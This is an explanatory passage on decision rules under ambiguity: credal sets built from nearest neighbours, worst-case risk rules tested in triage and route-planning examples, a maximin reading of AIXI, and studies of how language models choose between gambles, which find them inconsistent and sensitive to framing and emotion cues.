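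The study's other test of this kind shows even less difference between the designs. The first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process resets both each time. Maximin picks the second arm, which guarantees at least 0.4 on average. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination, and some picked the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second. Their program handles only problems with few hypotheses and no multi-step plans, so the tests provide little evidence about agents that book journeys.

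### Learning a set from nearby examples

Löhr and colleagues work with neural networks and real images. Their method starts with an ordinary trained network, which turns each input into a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. To classify a new image, the program finds the 200 nearest training examples and weights each by its similarity. The weighted counts give an estimate for each class, and a relative-likelihood cut around that estimate gives the credal set. If $e$ is the total weight of the neighbours and $\alpha$ the cut, the set contains every distribution whose distance from the estimate, measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most

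$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e}.$$

An image unlike anything in the training data has little weight around it, so its set of probabilities is wide. Methods that measure disagreement among several networks often miss such cases. The new method needs only one network, so training it takes about a tenth of the computation that competing ensembles require.

The decision rule is stricter than plain maximin. Löhr and colleagues want to limit the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst tenth. Their rule sets a threshold $v$, counts only the part of a loss above it, and chooses the action $a$ that achieves

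$$\min_a\ \max_{q\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_q\big[\max(\text{loss}(a)-v,\ 0)\big].$$

The program uses held-out data to choose the threshold. If the "worst share" is all cases, the rule becomes ordinary maximin. Otherwise it adds an aversion to known risks on top of the aversion to ambiguity. This addition makes sense for a loss that only measures errors or costs, but the booking agent's scores already include a dislike of gambling, so the rule would count it twice.

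The sets widen on unfamiliar images. After training on a collection of everyday photographs, the program used the uncertainty of its sets to tell those photographs from images in other collections. The standard score for this test is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. The new method scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on six collections, slightly ahead of the best rival each time. The gap was much larger for a network trained on images of blood cells. On images of the retina, for example, the method scored 0.995 and the best rival 0.337, so the rival was usually more certain about the unfamiliar retina images than about the familiar blood cells.

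On deliberately corrupted images of tissue, the full method equalled or beat its rivals on worst-case losses, and its lead grew as the corruption became more severe. It performed slightly worse on average on clean images. The size of the lead depends partly on the measure of loss, because the logarithmic loss that Löhr and colleagues mainly used has no upper limit and penalizes confident errors very heavily. With a bounded measure, the gap did not grow as much. They also found that a program that gives every class the same probability does well on the worst cases but has a much higher average loss, so good worst-case results alone do not show that a set of probabilities is useful.

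In a simulated hospital triage, sending home a patient with sepsis incurs a loss of 20, and unnecessary treatment incurs a loss of between 4 and 8. The training data include only about six patients from a group whose sepsis causes unusual symptoms. Compared with a program that minimised expected loss using its best estimate, the credal method, which builds its sets from nearby examples, cut the average loss in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same cautious rule to a single estimate, or to sets from an ensemble, sent nearly every patient to intensive care and roughly tripled the average loss. The credal method's advantage came from the shortage of data. With 30 unusual sepsis cases in the training data, the ensemble's sets did slightly better, at 6.36 against 6.49.

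### Taking the detour

Löhr and colleagues also tested an agent that plans a car journey from a fixed set of past observations. A short, 8-step route crosses three hazardous squares, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so about 27 per cent of drives on this route end in a crash. Drives on a 26-step detour never end in a crash. The reward, which includes the loss from a crash, averages 20.4 on the short route and 14 on the detour.

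If the agent has observed a hazardous square $k$ times without a crash, its best estimate of the danger is zero. With a cut of 0.15, however, the upper limit of its set is $1-0.15^{1/k}$, which is 0.85 after one observation and still 0.21 after eight. The agent that used sets never crashed, however few observations it had. An agent that applied the same rule to its best estimates drove into the hazard until it had observed enough crashes. On a larger map, where the short route had about a 13 per cent chance of a crash, this second agent still crossed the hazard in 73 per cent of trials after 90 observations of each hazardous square. It was safe only with 167 or more.

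The comparison between these two cautious agents is the best evidence for using sets of probabilities, because the agents differ only in their beliefs. The agent that maximised expected reward crashed in 27 per cent of drives, but its average reward was 19.1, against 14 for the detour. If the reward measured everything the user cared about, that agent served the user better. The zero crash rate is an improvement only for someone who wants extra protection against bad results.

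Caution also depended on the agent having enough data about a safe alternative. Even with 1,000 observations of each ordinary square, the worst-case chance of a crash along the whole detour was 4.6 per cent. With much less data about the detour, the agent would not have chosen it under the same rule. Likewise, a maximin booking agent prefers the train because it is sure that the train will run. If it knew as little about the railway as about the airline, it might not choose the train.

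### Missing probabilities in AIXI

Credal sets also appear in the theory of AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. Some of its hypotheses stop making predictions partway through, so the probabilities of what happens next can add up to less than 1. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.

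Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. Suppose the hypotheses together give "no strike" 0.5 and "strike" 0.1, and the other 0.4 belongs to hypotheses that predict nothing. The credal set contains every way of dividing the 0.4 between the two outcomes, so the chance of a strike lies between 0.1 and 0.5, as in the booking example. The Choquet integral, a method of averaging, assigns the missing probability to each ticket's worst outcome, which gives the ticket's lower expectation.

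Under this interpretation, AIXI can be a maximin agent without changing its choices. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is a future of zero rewards, which is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter find that the maximin version also has a technical advantage, since for suitable utilities a program can approach the agent's values steadily from below. But they caution that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. Another option is to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The chance of a strike would then be 1/6, and the booking agent would buy Basic.

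### How language models choose

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots rely on language models, which do not come with an explicit credal set or decision rule. Researchers can only infer how a model handles uncertainty by examining its choices or what it writes.

Most tests concern risk. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between pairs of gambles, described either by stated odds or by a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The leading models trained for reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like an agent that maximises expected payoff, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their choices also changed with the order of the options and with whether the same gamble was framed as a gain or a loss. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training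 in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

All the leading models moved away from maximising expected payoff when they saw past outcomes instead of odds, and the conversational ones moved a long way. A booking agent might therefore choose one ticket when given a 30 per cent forecast of a strike and another when given a record of 6 strikes in 20 days. Even the reasoning models' results are only partly reassuring, because the benchmark was expected money, and a user who dislikes gambling with money needs an agent that maximises something else.

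Two studies from 2026 use gambles like Ellsberg's, but only one of them tests for ambiguity aversion. In *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, Helzner (2026) gave 30 urn gambles to GPT-4o, some with known contents and others with partly unknown ones, and varied the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random when raised. The study estimated how closely the choices followed expected utility, with higher numbers meaning a closer fit. The estimate fell from about 110 at a temperature of 0 to about 52 at 1.5. Helzner concludes that the choice of model matters more than the task, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a weaker effect. That conclusion is doubtful for the urn gambles, because Claude's temperature only goes up to 1, and over that range the probability that the fit declines was about 0.77 for both models.

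The study did not check whether GPT-4o treated the unknown urns differently from the known ones. In *From Insurance to Urns*, Helzner warns against confusing a study that uses Ellsberg-style gambles with a test for ambiguity aversion. The statistical method also assumes expected utility, so it could not have revealed a credal set.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a bet with a known even chance or one with an unknown chance, and found near-complete ambiguity aversion. Yet Qwen3-4B, the small reasoning model they studied most closely, was almost neutral towards known risks. A maximin agent whose utility is money would behave the same way. But the preference was easy to change, and a user would not want an agent's caution to depend on the tone of a message. Telling the model to be sad made it slightly more averse to the unknown bet, while adding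 a "sadness" signal directly to its internal calculations made it less averse.

A preference for the known bet also has several possible explanations. The model might have something like a credal set, or it might give the unknown bet a single probability a little below one half. It might also have learned the usual human answer from the many discussions of Ellsberg's urns in its training text. Offering the model bets on both sides of the same unknown could rule out the single probability, but it would not distinguish a credal set from imitation of human answers.

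*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that when models are asked for probabilities, the confidence they state is often too high. In earlier work it cites, asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one, made the stated probabilities more accurate on two sets of questions and less accurate on a third. When a model produces several estimates in one reply, each can influence the next, so a designer should not treat their range as a range of independent forecasts. The separately trained add-ons that Manchingal and colleagues use avoid this problem, but they may all share the underlying model's mistakes.

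A model can also make choices that don't match the probabilities it gives. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky investment. Cheerful images made them choose the risky one 16.8 percentage points more often but hardly changed the probabilities they gave. So if a booking agent's model puts the chance of a strike between 0.1 and 0.5, the designer can't assume that the model will use that range to choose a ticket. A safer design uses the model to find the forecasts and an ordinary program to store the range and apply the decision rule. The calculation is then easy to check, though the range still depends on what the model found.
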